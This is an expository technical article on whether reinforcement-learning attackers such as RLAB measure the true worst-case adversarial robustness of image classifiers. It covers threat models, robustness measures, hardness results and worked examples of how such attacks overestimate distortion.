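# Whether a reinforcement learning attacker measures a model's true worst-case robustness

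## Worst-case robustness and attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The worst-case robustness of a machine-learning model is its performance on the most damaging input that an adversary is allowed to give it. An image classifier, for instance, takes in a picture as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. In an example from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a neural network labels a picture "whale" but changes the label to "turtle" when a faint pattern is added, although a person still sees a whale. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the changes behind such examples as small but intentionally worst-case, meaning that they are chosen from all the available small changes for the harm they do.

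In worst-case testing, an adversary picks the conditions instead of sampling them at random. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a system that fails under one random condition in a billion. A test of a million random conditions has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost certainly pass, but an adversary who searches for the failure may find it. The result of that search depends on the adversary. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples give a decent estimate of average performance, but they don't establish the worst case, which nobody can compute exactly for most models of interest.

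Researchers approximate a model's worst-case robustness with an attack, a procedure that searches for damaging inputs. Some attacks train this procedure with reinforcement learning (RL) and use the attacker's results as an estimate of the model's robustness. One published measure of this kind uses RLAB, an RL attacker for image classifiers. Whether such an estimate is close to the true worst case depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, so researchers must specify that first.

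### The threat model and the size of a change

A threat model states what an attacker may change, what it may know and what resources it may use. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a whale with one of a turtle.

A threat model includes the attacker's goal. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which need a particular wrong label. A threat model also includes the perturbation set, which is all the altered versions of a given input that the attacker may use. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, adds that every input in the set should have the same true label as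 the original. Otherwise, a model might be right to change its answer.

For images the usual perturbation set is a ball: every picture within some distance ε of the original. The L2 distance squares the change to each number in the picture, adds up the squares and takes the root:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Here δ is the list of changes. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. *RobustBench* limits the L2 distance to 0.5 on these pictures. An attacker can reach that limit by changing one number by half the range from black to full brightness, or by changing all 3,072 by about 0.009 each, a little more than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A common alternative, the L∞ distance, counts only the largest change to any single number, so an attacker who has changed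 one number can change all the others by the same amount without increasing the distance.

Limiting perturbations to a ball around the original input is a convention, and Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly. Someone who disguises malicious software needs the altered program to still do its damage, but has no reason to keep the alteration small. For a language model, the perturbation set may be any text the attacker can type or plant in a document the model will read. This set has no obvious radius, and defining what belongs to it is a good part of the work.

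### Two measures of robustness

The first of the two standard measures is minimal distortion, the size of the smallest change that alters the label. For a classifier f and an input x,

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖₂ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this the robustness of the classifier at the point x. They measure the robustness of a whole classifier by dividing this value by the length of x and averaging over the data.

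The smallest change that flips a classifier's answer can be calculated exactly when the classifier is linear. Suppose that a classifier with two input numbers computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and decides by the sign of the result. At the point (3, 4) the result is 20. The shortest path to the boundary is parallel to the weight vector (3, 4), and its length is the result divided by the length of that vector, or 20 / 5 = 4. Moving by (−2.4, −3.2) lands exactly on the boundary, and any further step in that direction flips the answer. A deep network has no such formula, because its boundary is curved. *DeepFool* describes an attack that treats the boundary as flat near the current point, steps towards it, and repeats until the label changes. The paper states that this attack is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

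Robust accuracy fixes the budget in advance and asks how many inputs survive:

RA(ε) = the share of inputs (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

where y is the true label. The words "for every" carry the difficulty. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is intractable in general, and NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently) even for networks with a single layer. An attack can only estimate robust accuracy from above, since a change that the attacker missed still counts against the model.

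The two measures are closely related, since an input counts towards RA(ε) when the model labels it correctly and its minimal distortion exceeds ε. They can still rank models differently. Suppose two classifiers make no errors on unaltered pictures. In classifier A every picture has a minimal distortion of 0.6, while in classifier B half the pictures have 0.1 and the other half 1.5. B has the larger average, 0.8 against 0.6. At a budget of 0.5, though, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. At a budget of 1.0, A drops to zero and B stays at 50%. In practice, published work has disagreed over which of two network designs is more robust, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the disagreement to the different budgets the two sides used. Dong and colleagues prefer to plot accuracy against a range of budgets.

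Papers on attacks often report a third number, the attack success rate, but its denominator varies. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only the inputs that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count every input whose predicted label changes. If the model has perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs, both versions equal one minus the measured robust accuracy. Otherwise, the reader has to convert the success rate to robust accuracy. For example, if a model gets 90% of pictures right and an attack flips 40% of those, the measured robust accuracy is 54%, not 60%.

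### What the attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. For a neural network, the most useful part of that knowledge is the gradient, which lists how fast the model's error rises as each number in the input rises. If the input is an image, a white-box attacker can use the gradient to find which way to change all the pixels at once to increase the error.

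A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and often works by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. Dong and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees the probability the model gives each label, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the predicted label. They also describe attackers who build a substitute model and attack it, hoping the same images will fool the target. The query budget, which is the maximum number of times the attacker may run the target model, matters a great deal when queries are the attacker's only source of information.

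The most damaging image in the perturbation ball is the same whether or not the attacker can see gradients, and access affects only the chance of finding it. A low success rate for a black-box attacker may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attacker lacked information. That rate may still be the right measure for someone concerned about outsiders with a thousand queries and no inside knowledge, but that concern is narrower than worst-case robustness. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues treat robustness against white-box attackers as implying robustness against black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

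Square Attack and AutoAttack are established attacks commonly used to test the robustness of image classifiers. Square Attack is a score-based black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes. AutoAttack runs three gradient-based attacks and then Square Attack, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the model misclassify. Both are ready-made, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a ready-made attack may fail against a new defence for reasons that have little to do with robustness. They call for adaptive attacks, which are designed or trained against the specific model being tested.

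### An attacker that learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) treats the attacker's task as a reinforcement learning problem, and its design shows what each part of such a problem corresponds to in an attack.

The state is what the attacker knows at each step: the picture as altered so far, its true label, and the probabilities that the target model returns for it. An action selects a few numbers in the picture (five in the experiments) and changes each by at most 0.05. The target model then runs once on the altered picture, and the attacker keeps the change only if the model's confidence in the true label has fallen. The reward is the drop in the logarithm of that confidence, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a reward of about 0.41.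 An episode is one attempt on one picture, and it ends when the predicted label changes or the steps run out. The policy is a neural network that turns a state into an action, and training changes its weights.

The agent learns to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, and the return is the total fall in log-confidence from the first picture to the last. With γ = 0.9, a reward at the tenth step counts for 39% as much as the same reward at the first, which favours attacks that work quickly. Domico and colleagues also have a version that seeks small changes by adding a penalty for growth in the L2 distance. The penalty's weight sets how much distortion a given drop in confidence is worth. The experimenters choose that weight,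 so they partly determine how much distortion the attacker ends up with.

This attacker can miss the worst case for two reasons. First, training raises the average return over many pictures, whereas robust accuracy depends on the most damaging change to each picture. A policy can therefore do very well on average and still miss the one change that would fool the model on a picture that is hard to attack. Second, the attacker rejects any change that makes the model more confident than before. If every route to a damaging picture requires such a change, the attacker will never reach it, however long it trains.

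Most attacks are what Domico and colleagues call stateless. Square Attack, for example, starts afresh on every picture and uses nothing from earlier ones. A trained policy uses what it learned on earlier pictures. If the same kind of nudge tends to fool the target on many pictures, the policy can try it early on the next one and need fewer queries. This can hurt on a picture unlike those in training, where a fresh search isn't biased toward nudges that worked before. A count of queries per picture after training also leaves out the queries the policy used during training. Not all RL attacks carry experience between pictures. According to Domico and colleagues, earlier uses of RL in this field mostly optimised over each input independently.

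### What it would take for the measure to be right

Formal verification is the field that proves properties of programs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true". A sound robustness verifier therefore never labels a fragile input safe, though it may return no answer or fail to clear an input that is safe. A verifier is complete if it returns "true" for every safe input.

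Szász and colleagues point out that a heuristic attack, if its failure to find a damaging change is taken to mean the input is safe, is complete but not sound. Completeness means little here, since a program that called every input safe would also be complete. The attack is not sound because it can miss a damaging change that exists. People who test verifiers face the same problem. According to *SoundnessBench* (2024), a verifier's claim remains hard to check when attacks find no counterexample. By the verification standard, a failed attack does not show that a model is robust, whether the attacker was trained by RL or written by hand.

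People who report attack results usually want to support one of three claims, all weaker than a measurement of true worst-case robustness. The weakest is that failures exist. One successful attack proves this, because anyone can run the model on the altered input and check that the change lies within the perturbation set. It doesn't matter how the attacker found that input or how often it failed on others.

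An attacker that overestimates robustness can still rank two models correctly if its overestimates differ by less than the models' true robustness does. Suppose that model A has a true robust accuracy of 50% and model B has 45%, but the attacker measures 52% for A and 58% for B. B wrongly ranks higher because the attacker did worse against it. Some defences cause this by disrupting the signal that an attack follows without removing the damaging inputs. Carlini and colleagues describe the gradient version, known as gradient masking. An RL attacker that learns from confidence scores could have a similar problem with a model whose scores barely change until the label flips.

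The most demanding use of measured robustness is to treat it as close to the model's true robustness. This requires the overestimate to be small for each model. If no overestimate exceeds three percentage points, for example, the attacker also correctly ranks any two models whose true values differ by more than three points. However, a correct ranking does not imply small overestimates. If an attacker measures 50% and 60% for two models whose true values are 20% and 30%, it ranks them correctly, but each measured value is at least twice the true one.

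## Theory: what an attack's result proves about the worst case

### A bound in one direction

If an attack flips a model's answer on input x with a change of size u, the minimal distortion d(x) can be no larger than u:

d(x) ≤ u

A failed attack gives no bound in the other direction, because it leaves other changes untested. Tang (2022) notes in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* that an attack's failure at radius ε doesn't guarantee that the model is safe at ε.

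Even a long search can miss many adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack, repeatedly changes the image in a direction given by the gradient and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed ball. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares a heavy version of PGD with a different attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. Their upper bounds on the classifier's robust accuracy differed by more than 22%.

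Over a whole data set, measured robust accuracy is likewise an upper bound, but measured average distortion isn't always one. If two pictures have minimal distortions of 1 and 5, and an attack flips the first with a change of 1.2 but fails on the second, the average over successes is 1.2, while the true average is 3. An average that leaves out failures therefore gives no bound on the true average, and it can make a model look more fragile than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) avoids this problem because its attacks succeeded on every picture, and it accurately calls the resulting averages "attack-specific robustness".

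The bound also can't show which of two models is more robust, since the attack may overestimate one model's robustness more than the other's. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) uses attack distances to compare how far different parts of a data set lie from a classifier's boundary. It cautions that these distances are guaranteed upper bounds on the true distances but may not behave like them. To prove that model B is more robust than model A, a researcher needs a lower bound on B's robustness that exceeds an upper bound on A's. Only a proof can supply that lower bound, which is called a certified bound.

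### Why fast attacks come without a guarantee

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call an attack exact if it always finds the smallest damaging change or, for a fixed budget, succeeds whenever a damaging change exists. They call every other attack heuristic. If an exact attack failed, that would prove the model robust on that input. Exact methods exist but are slow, and complexity theory gives reason to expect that no fast one exists for neural networks in general.

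The main result concerns ReLU networks, whose units compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace it with zero if it is negative. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to such a network meets given linear conditions on the input and output. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

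The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has a list of on/off variables and a list of clauses, each of which names three conditions and needs at least one of them to hold. The network receives each variable as a 0 or a 1. For a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

y is 1 if at least one of the three conditions is 1, and 0 otherwise. For a condition that requires a variable to be off, the network first computes 1 minus that variable. It then adds up the y values, and the total equals the number of clauses only when the input solves the puzzle. Extra units deal with inputs between 0 and 1. A fast method that always found an input that reaches this total, when one existed, would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

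Marro and Lombardi extend the result to attacks. Given a ReLU classifier, an input and a budget, deciding whether the ball contains a damaging change is NP-complete, and verifying that it contains none is coNP-complete. This difference matches the one-sided bound, because a damaging input is itself a short proof that one exists, but researchers know of no comparably short proof of absence that works for every network.

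*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that even approximating the minimal distortion with a guarantee can be computationally intractable. The paper measures changes to an input by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to each number. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the minimal distortion, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons that factor is about 9, although the theorem concerns growth with n rather than any one size. The same limit applies to attackers, because if an attacker could guarantee that its distortion was at most α times the minimum, dividing that distortion by α would give a proved lower bound.

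These theorems are about the worst network as well as the worst input. Marro and Lombardi say that their proofs pick networks without regard to how likely they are to arise in practice. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that the hard cases don't depend on finely tuned weights, since a little random noise doesn't remove them, even for networks with one hidden layer. If randomised algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently, no always-correct verifier has a fast expected running time on the noisy versions of every network. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. The theorems only rule out a fast attack that comes with a guarantee for every network, so a heuristic attack may still do very well on a particular image classifier.

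Exact methods also have practical limits. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so a solver may have to examine up to 2ⁿ cases for a network with n of them. The *Reluplex* solver avoids examining most of these cases, and Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units. Checking a single input on a network of that size can still take a few hours, according to Weng and colleagues. Image classifiers are usually much larger, so people who test them mostly rely on heuristic attackers, such as an RL attacker with a limited number of queries.

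### Four sources of overestimate

An RL attacker can overestimate minimal distortion because of its actions, its reward, a policy shared across many inputs, or an incomplete search. To separate these, take one picture and define five distortions:

- d is the true minimal distortion.
- d₁ is the smallest label-flipping change that the attacker's actions can produce.
- d₂ is the size of the change that earns the highest reward on this picture.
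- d₃ is the size of the change made on this picture by the policy with the best average reward over all the training pictures.
- u is the size of the change made by the policy that training actually produced.

If all these changes flip the label, the overestimate is

u − d = (d₁ − d) + (d₂ − d₁) + (d₃ − d₂) + (u − d₃)

The total gap and the gaps due to actions and reward can't be negative, but the other two can. A half-trained policy may happen to find a smaller change than the one that earns the most reward, so its result can get worse as training continues.

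The action gap, d₁ − d, comes from changes that the attacker cannot make. Domico and colleagues' attacker alters five numbers in a picture per step, so it would need at least 615 steps to alter all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture. If the episode ends sooner, the attacker cannot make any change that alters every number. More training has no effect on this gap, because training only teaches the attacker to choose among the actions it has. To narrow the gap, the experimenter has to change the actions or allow more steps.

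The reward gap, d₂ − d₁, can persist even when the reward includes a penalty for distortion. Suppose an attacker earns the fall in log-confidence minus λ times the L2 distance. The model starts with a confidence of 0.9 in a picture's true label, and two single-step attacks can flip the label. One has size 0.5 and leaves the confidence at 0.45, which earns 0.69 − 0.5λ. The other has size 1.0 and leaves it at 0.05, which earns 2.89 − λ. Doing nothing earns zero. The large attack earns the most for any λ below 2.89, and doing nothing earns the most above that. No penalty weight makes the small attack the best choice, so a perfectly trained attacker reports either twice the distortion needed or a failure. A bonus for flipping the label can fix this example. With a bonus of 2 and λ = 5, the small attack earns 0.19 and the large one loses 0.11, but other pictures may need other values. More training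 doesn't close the reward gap and may widen the total overestimate, because it brings the attacker closer to the behaviour that earns the most reward.

The gap from sharing one policy, d₃ − d₂, arises because training improves the attacker's average result, while worst-case robustness depends on the worst case for each picture. These goals conflict when one set of network weights can't produce the best response to every picture. Suppose that nine pictures in ten flip under one pattern of changes and the tenth only under another, and the policy can't tell the two kinds apart. It earns the best average by always using the first pattern. The measured robust accuracy is then 10%, although the true value is zero. More training, perhaps with a larger policy network, may teach the attacker to distinguish the two kinds, but it guarantees nothing about pictures outside the training set. Training a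 new policy for each picture removes the conflict but takes many more queries.

Averaging over runs causes a simpler problem when a policy chooses its actions partly at random. If three runs on one picture flip the label with distortions of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1, each value is a valid upper bound on the smallest distortion that flips it, and 0.4 is the tightest. Reporting the average of 0.8 needlessly doubles the estimate.

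More training most directly reduces the search gap, u − d₃, but only while the attacker keeps trying new things. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that PGD with a fixed step size often returns to a picture it has already visited and then repeats the same sequence forever, so further iterations test nothing new. They also report that some pictures flip only after thousands of iterations, so stopping early without checking for a cycle can miss real failures. An RL attacker can get stuck in a similar way if its policy settles on a few habitual actions and stops exploring. Its success rate then levels off, just as it would if it had reached the limit of what any attacker could do.

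### A perfectly trained attacker that ranks two models wrongly

In a linear model, the action gap alone can reverse a ranking. Model A has weights (3, 4) and model B has weights (5, 0). On a given input, A's score is 10 above the point at which its answer flips, and B's is 11 above. The minimal distortion is this margin divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 5 for both models. The true values are therefore 10 / 5 = 2.0 for A and 11 / 5 = 2.2 for B, so B is more robust.

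Suppose an attacker can change only one of the two input numbers. The smallest change it can make to flip A is 10 / 4 = 2.5, applied to the second number, whose weight is 4. The smallest change it can make to flip B is 11 / 5 = 2.2, applied to the first number. No amount of training can enable this attacker to flip either input with a smaller change.

| Model | Weights | Margin | True minimal distortion | One-number attacker |
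|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 10 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| B | (5, 0) | 11 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The attacker wrongly ranks A as more robust. It measures B's robustness exactly, because B's smallest damaging change alters only one number, but it overestimates A's by 25%, because A's smallest damaging change alters both numbers, by 1.2 and 1.6. If the attacker could take several steps and alter a different number in each, it could reach this change and rank the models correctly.

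*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives a formula for such cases. When an attacker of a linear model can move only in certain directions, its smallest damaging change is the margin divided by the length of the part of the weight vector in those directions. If the attacker is limited to one number, the overestimate therefore depends on how evenly the weights are spread. The attacker reports about 55 times the true value when there are 3,072 equal weights, and exactly the true value when all the weight is on one number, so comparing two models this way partly measures how spread out their weights are.

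Selecting models by an attack's result can widen the gap between that result and the worst case. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, describe this problem for models trained against a heuristic attack. Training lowers the loss that the attack achieves, and this loss looks lowest where the attack falls furthest short of the worst case, so training can steer the model towards parameters for which the attack is weak. A developer who tests twenty models and keeps the one with the best score runs a similar risk, because that model may be the one on which the attack fell furthest short.

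### What reinforcement learning guarantees

Reinforcement learning does have theorems under which training finds the best policy. The clearest of them apply to problems small enough to fit in a table. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps one table entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm updates it:

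Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, α is the step size, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The table converges to the true values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, γ is below 1 and the algorithm visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The step sizes must also shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.

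Convergence relies on discounting. If every entry is wrong by at most e, the discounted value of the next state is wrong by at most γe, so each full round of exact updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds are enough to cut the error to a tenth.

For an attack on one picture, the states are the altered versions of that picture, so returning to every pair of state and action means trying every altered picture that the actions can produce. That exhaustive search would already find the smallest damaging change within the attacker's reach, so the guarantee adds little. The guarantee also doesn't conflict with the hardness results, because the table is enormous. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can only stay the same or move up or down by one brightness step, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ altered pictures.

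RL attackers use a neural network instead of a table so that what they learn from one state carries over to similar ones. This breaks the argument for convergence, since an update that corrects the estimated value of one state can make the estimate for another worse. Q-learning with a neural network can even diverge with unlimited data. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's weights directly to raise the average return, are guaranteed under suitable conditions only to approach a point where small adjustments no longer help, and a very different policy might do much better. The theorems also describe what happens in the limit, while real training stops when the query budget runs out. The same problems arise when the target is an agent that acts step by step, even though researchers have proved that its best adversary is the solution to an RL problem.

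Even full convergence would not close the action gap or the reward gap. The theorems guarantee the highest return only for the actions and reward that the experimenter chose. The one-number attacker already achieves that return for both models, yet its results rank them in the wrong order.

### How far random noise falls short

Random noise makes a useful baseline because its overestimate for a linear model follows from simple geometry. Suppose that an attacker picks a random direction and moves along it, forwards or backwards, until the answer flips. Let θ be the angle between this direction and the weight vector. Only the part of the movement along the weight vector changes the score, so

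required distance = d(x) / |cos θ|

A random direction in n dimensions can be described by n numbers whose squares add up to 1. (Fawzi and colleagues write d for the number of dimensions, but d already stands for distortion here.) No axis is special, so each square averages 1/n. Since cos θ is the direction's component along the weight vector, its square also averages 1/n, and its size is typically about 1/√n. The noise therefore has to be roughly √n times the minimal distortion. For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072 and √n is about 55.

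This is a typical size, and individual directions vary widely. In high dimensions, the median random direction needs about 1.5√n times the minimal distortion, or 82 times for a CIFAR-10 picture. Some directions are almost perpendicular to the weight vector and need so much more that the theoretical average is infinite. An experimenter who uses random noise as a baseline should therefore report the median.

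Fawzi and colleagues prove that the factor falls to roughly √(n/m) if the attacker can use the best combination of m random directions. When m is 1% of n, the attacker needs only about ten times the minimal distortion. They extend the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat. In experiments on four image networks, with m between 1% and 25% of n, the average distortion was within 10% of the prediction. However, they estimated the minimal distortions with a method similar to *DeepFool*, so the experiments compare one attack's results with another's rather than with exact values.

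The attacker can also reduce the factor by choosing where to put the noise, because it can avoid numbers that add to the distortion but hardly affect the score. If it adds random noise to only k of the n numbers, and these hold a share s of the model's total squared weight, the same argument gives a factor of √(k/s). If it picks the numbers at random, s is about k/n and the factor is still √n. But if it finds a square of 4 × 4 pixels (48 numbers, with three colours per pixel) that holds a quarter of the squared weight, the factor falls from 55 to √(48 / 0.25), or about 14. If k = 1, only one direction is left to choose, and the formula gives the 25% overestimate for model A, whose larger weight holds 16/25 of the squared weight.

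Feedback can help even an attacker that doesn't learn. It can try small random steps of equal size and keep only those that lower the score. The kept steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so N of them combined are only about √N times as long as one step, while their effects on the score add up. For a linear model, when N is much smaller than n, the factor is about 1.25√(n/N). For a CIFAR-10 picture, it is about 7 after 100 kept steps, or about 200 queries. So if a trained attacker beats plain random noise by a factor of eight, all of that advantage may come from keeping the steps that lower the score.

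Random noise overestimates distortion badly in high dimensions, but it does so by the same factor for linear models of the same input size. Models A and B have only two input numbers, so the median random direction needs √2 times the minimal distortion, or about 2.8 for A and 3.1 for B. Both values are further from the truth than the one-number attacker's 2.5 and 2.2, but they rank the models correctly.

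## A published robustness measure for image classifiers, examined closely

RLAB also attacks with random noise, but it chooses where in the image to add the noise and can remove it later. Researchers at Hewlett Packard Enterprise have developed it since 2022, and they present its final distortion as a measure of the classifier's robustness. The abstract of *Measuring Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this distortion as the minimum L2 distortion of Gaussian noise that causes a misclassification. In *Robustness and Visual Explanation for Black Box Image, Video, and ECG Signal*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2024) call the lowest distortion needed for misclassification a metric for robustness.

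In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025) liken the measure to DeepFool's minimal distortion, which they call consistent with their own goal. The goals do match, but an attacker that aims for the smallest change can still end up with a much larger one.

### How the attack works

RLAB divides each picture into square patches. The main experiments use 2 × 2-pixel patches on 224 × 224-pixel pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, so each picture has 12,544 patches. *Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the next steps.

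At every step, RLAB draws one small square of Gaussian noise from a prepared set, tries it on each patch of the image, and records how much the model's confidence in the true label changes. It also measures the change from removing earlier noise from a patch. It then makes two ranked lists of patches, one by how much adding noise lowers the model's confidence and the other by how little removing noise restores it.

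An RL agent receives both lists, the model's label probabilities, and the L2 distance at the last four steps. It then picks a whole number N from 1 to 8. RLAB adds noise to the top N + 1 patches on the first list and removes it from the top N on the second, for a net gain of one noisy patch. In the 2025 version, the agent picks the two numbers separately, but it must still remove noise from fewer patches than it adds noise to. The ranking determines which patches change, and the agent has no control over the pattern of the noise.

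The agent is a dueling deep Q-network (dueling DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. The network splits into two branches near its output. One estimates the value of the current state, and the other estimates how much better or worse each action is than the rest. Together they give Q(s, a). The split helps when the choice of N hardly matters, since the network can still learn which states are good. The discount factor is 0.95, so a reward 50 steps ahead counts only 8% as much as an immediate one, while the average attack on ImageNet takes more than 150 steps.

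The attack stops when the label changes or the step limit runs out. If the label has changed, RLAB removes noise patch by patch for as long as the label stays wrong. It starts with the patches whose removal reduces the L2 distance most while weakening the attack least. The remaining L2 distance is the reported distortion.

Sarkar and colleagues tested how much the learning contributes by replacing the agent with a tuned, fixed value of N. The fixed rule needed an average L2 distortion of 5.62 on ImageNet, compared with 4.03 for the trained agent. Training therefore cut the distortion by 28%, but the attack also worked without a learned policy.

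RLAB can't shape its noise, and this alone can make its distortions much larger than the smallest one that would flip the model's answer. One example is a linear model with random weights of similar size on all 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture. If an attacker tries one square of noise on every patch and keeps the 100 most damaging placements, the resulting pattern has to be about 14 times as large as the smallest distortion that flips the answer. Random noise over the whole picture would typically have to be about 388 times as large as that smallest distortion, so scanning the patches helps a lot. Real classifiers depend more on some parts of a picture than on others, which probably narrows the gap, but how much it narrows can't be determined from RLAB's results.

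### Removing noise and deep tree search

The 2022 abstract and the 2023 papers describe adding and removing noise as equivalent to a deep tree search, which game-playing programs use to look several moves ahead. The argument is that a program playing a board game must foresee the consequences of a move because it can't take the move back, whereas RLAB can undo a change that turns out badly. Sarkar and colleagues say this cuts the work from O(Nᵈ) to O(N), where N is now the work of evaluating one level and d is the number of moves a tree search looks ahead.

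RLAB does take less computation, but it leaves out the information that makes a tree search worthwhile. A scan measures the effect of each patch alone on the current image. A two-move search would also measure the effects of pairs, and 12,544 patches form about 79 million pairs.

Suppose a label flips when a margin of 10 falls to zero. Noise on patch A or patch B alone doesn't change the margin, but noise on both lowers it by 10. Noise on each of twenty other patches lowers it by 1. RLAB ranks those twenty above A and B, so it flips the label by adding noise to ten of them. If the noise on each patch has size s, the distortion is √10 × s, or about 3.2s. A two-move search would find A and B, with a distortion of √2 × s, or about 1.4s. The ability to undo moves doesn't help, because RLAB never tried A and B together. The clean-up doesn't help either, because removing the noise from any one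 of the ten patches restores the correct label.

Such combinations can arise in a deep network, where a unit may respond only when several inputs together push it past a threshold. In a linear model, the effects of separate patches add up, so when noise has the same size on every patch, ranking the patches one at a time gives the best order and a tree search would add nothing. The claim of equivalence therefore holds in this special case. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method more softly, as "mimicking" a deep tree search. The ablations in the 2023 and 2025 papers vary the noise, the patches and the way of choosing N, but none compares the method with a tree search, even on a small picture. These papers also give no proof of the "optimal convergence" mentioned in the earlier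 abstracts.

### What the reward favours

At each step the agent's reward is the gain in a quantity called probability dilution (PD), divided by the L2 distortion that the step adds:

reward = ΔPD / ΔL2

PD = −1/log(1/p₀) + 1/log(1/p₁) + 1/log(1/p₂) + …

Here p₀ is the model's probability for the true label, and p₁, p₂ and so on are its probabilities for the leading wrong labels. PD rises as probability moves from the true label to the others, but very unevenly. The first term alone raises PD by about 8 when p₀ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and by about 1 when p₀ falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Much of the reward can therefore come from making a confident prediction less confident, well before the label changes.

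The agent maximises the sum of these ratios, and the attack with the largest sum need not have the least distortion. Suppose that two attacks each flip the label in two steps, with a total PD gain of 2:

| Attack | PD gains | Added L2 | Return without discounting | Total distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.2 and 1.8 | 0.02 and 1.5 | 10 + 1.2 = 11.2 | 1.52 |

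A perfectly trained agent would choose the second attack and report 52% more distortion than necessary. A discount factor of 0.95 barely changes the returns, which become 3.9 and 11.14.

The second attack gets the higher return because a tiny step with a good ratio counts as much as a large step with a poor one. If the reward were total gain divided by total distortion, the first attack would score 2.0 and the second 1.3, which ranks them correctly. Summing the ratios also rewards extra steps. If the first attack made the same progress in four steps, each gaining 0.5 and adding 0.25 distortion, its return would double to 8 while its total distortion stayed at 1.0.

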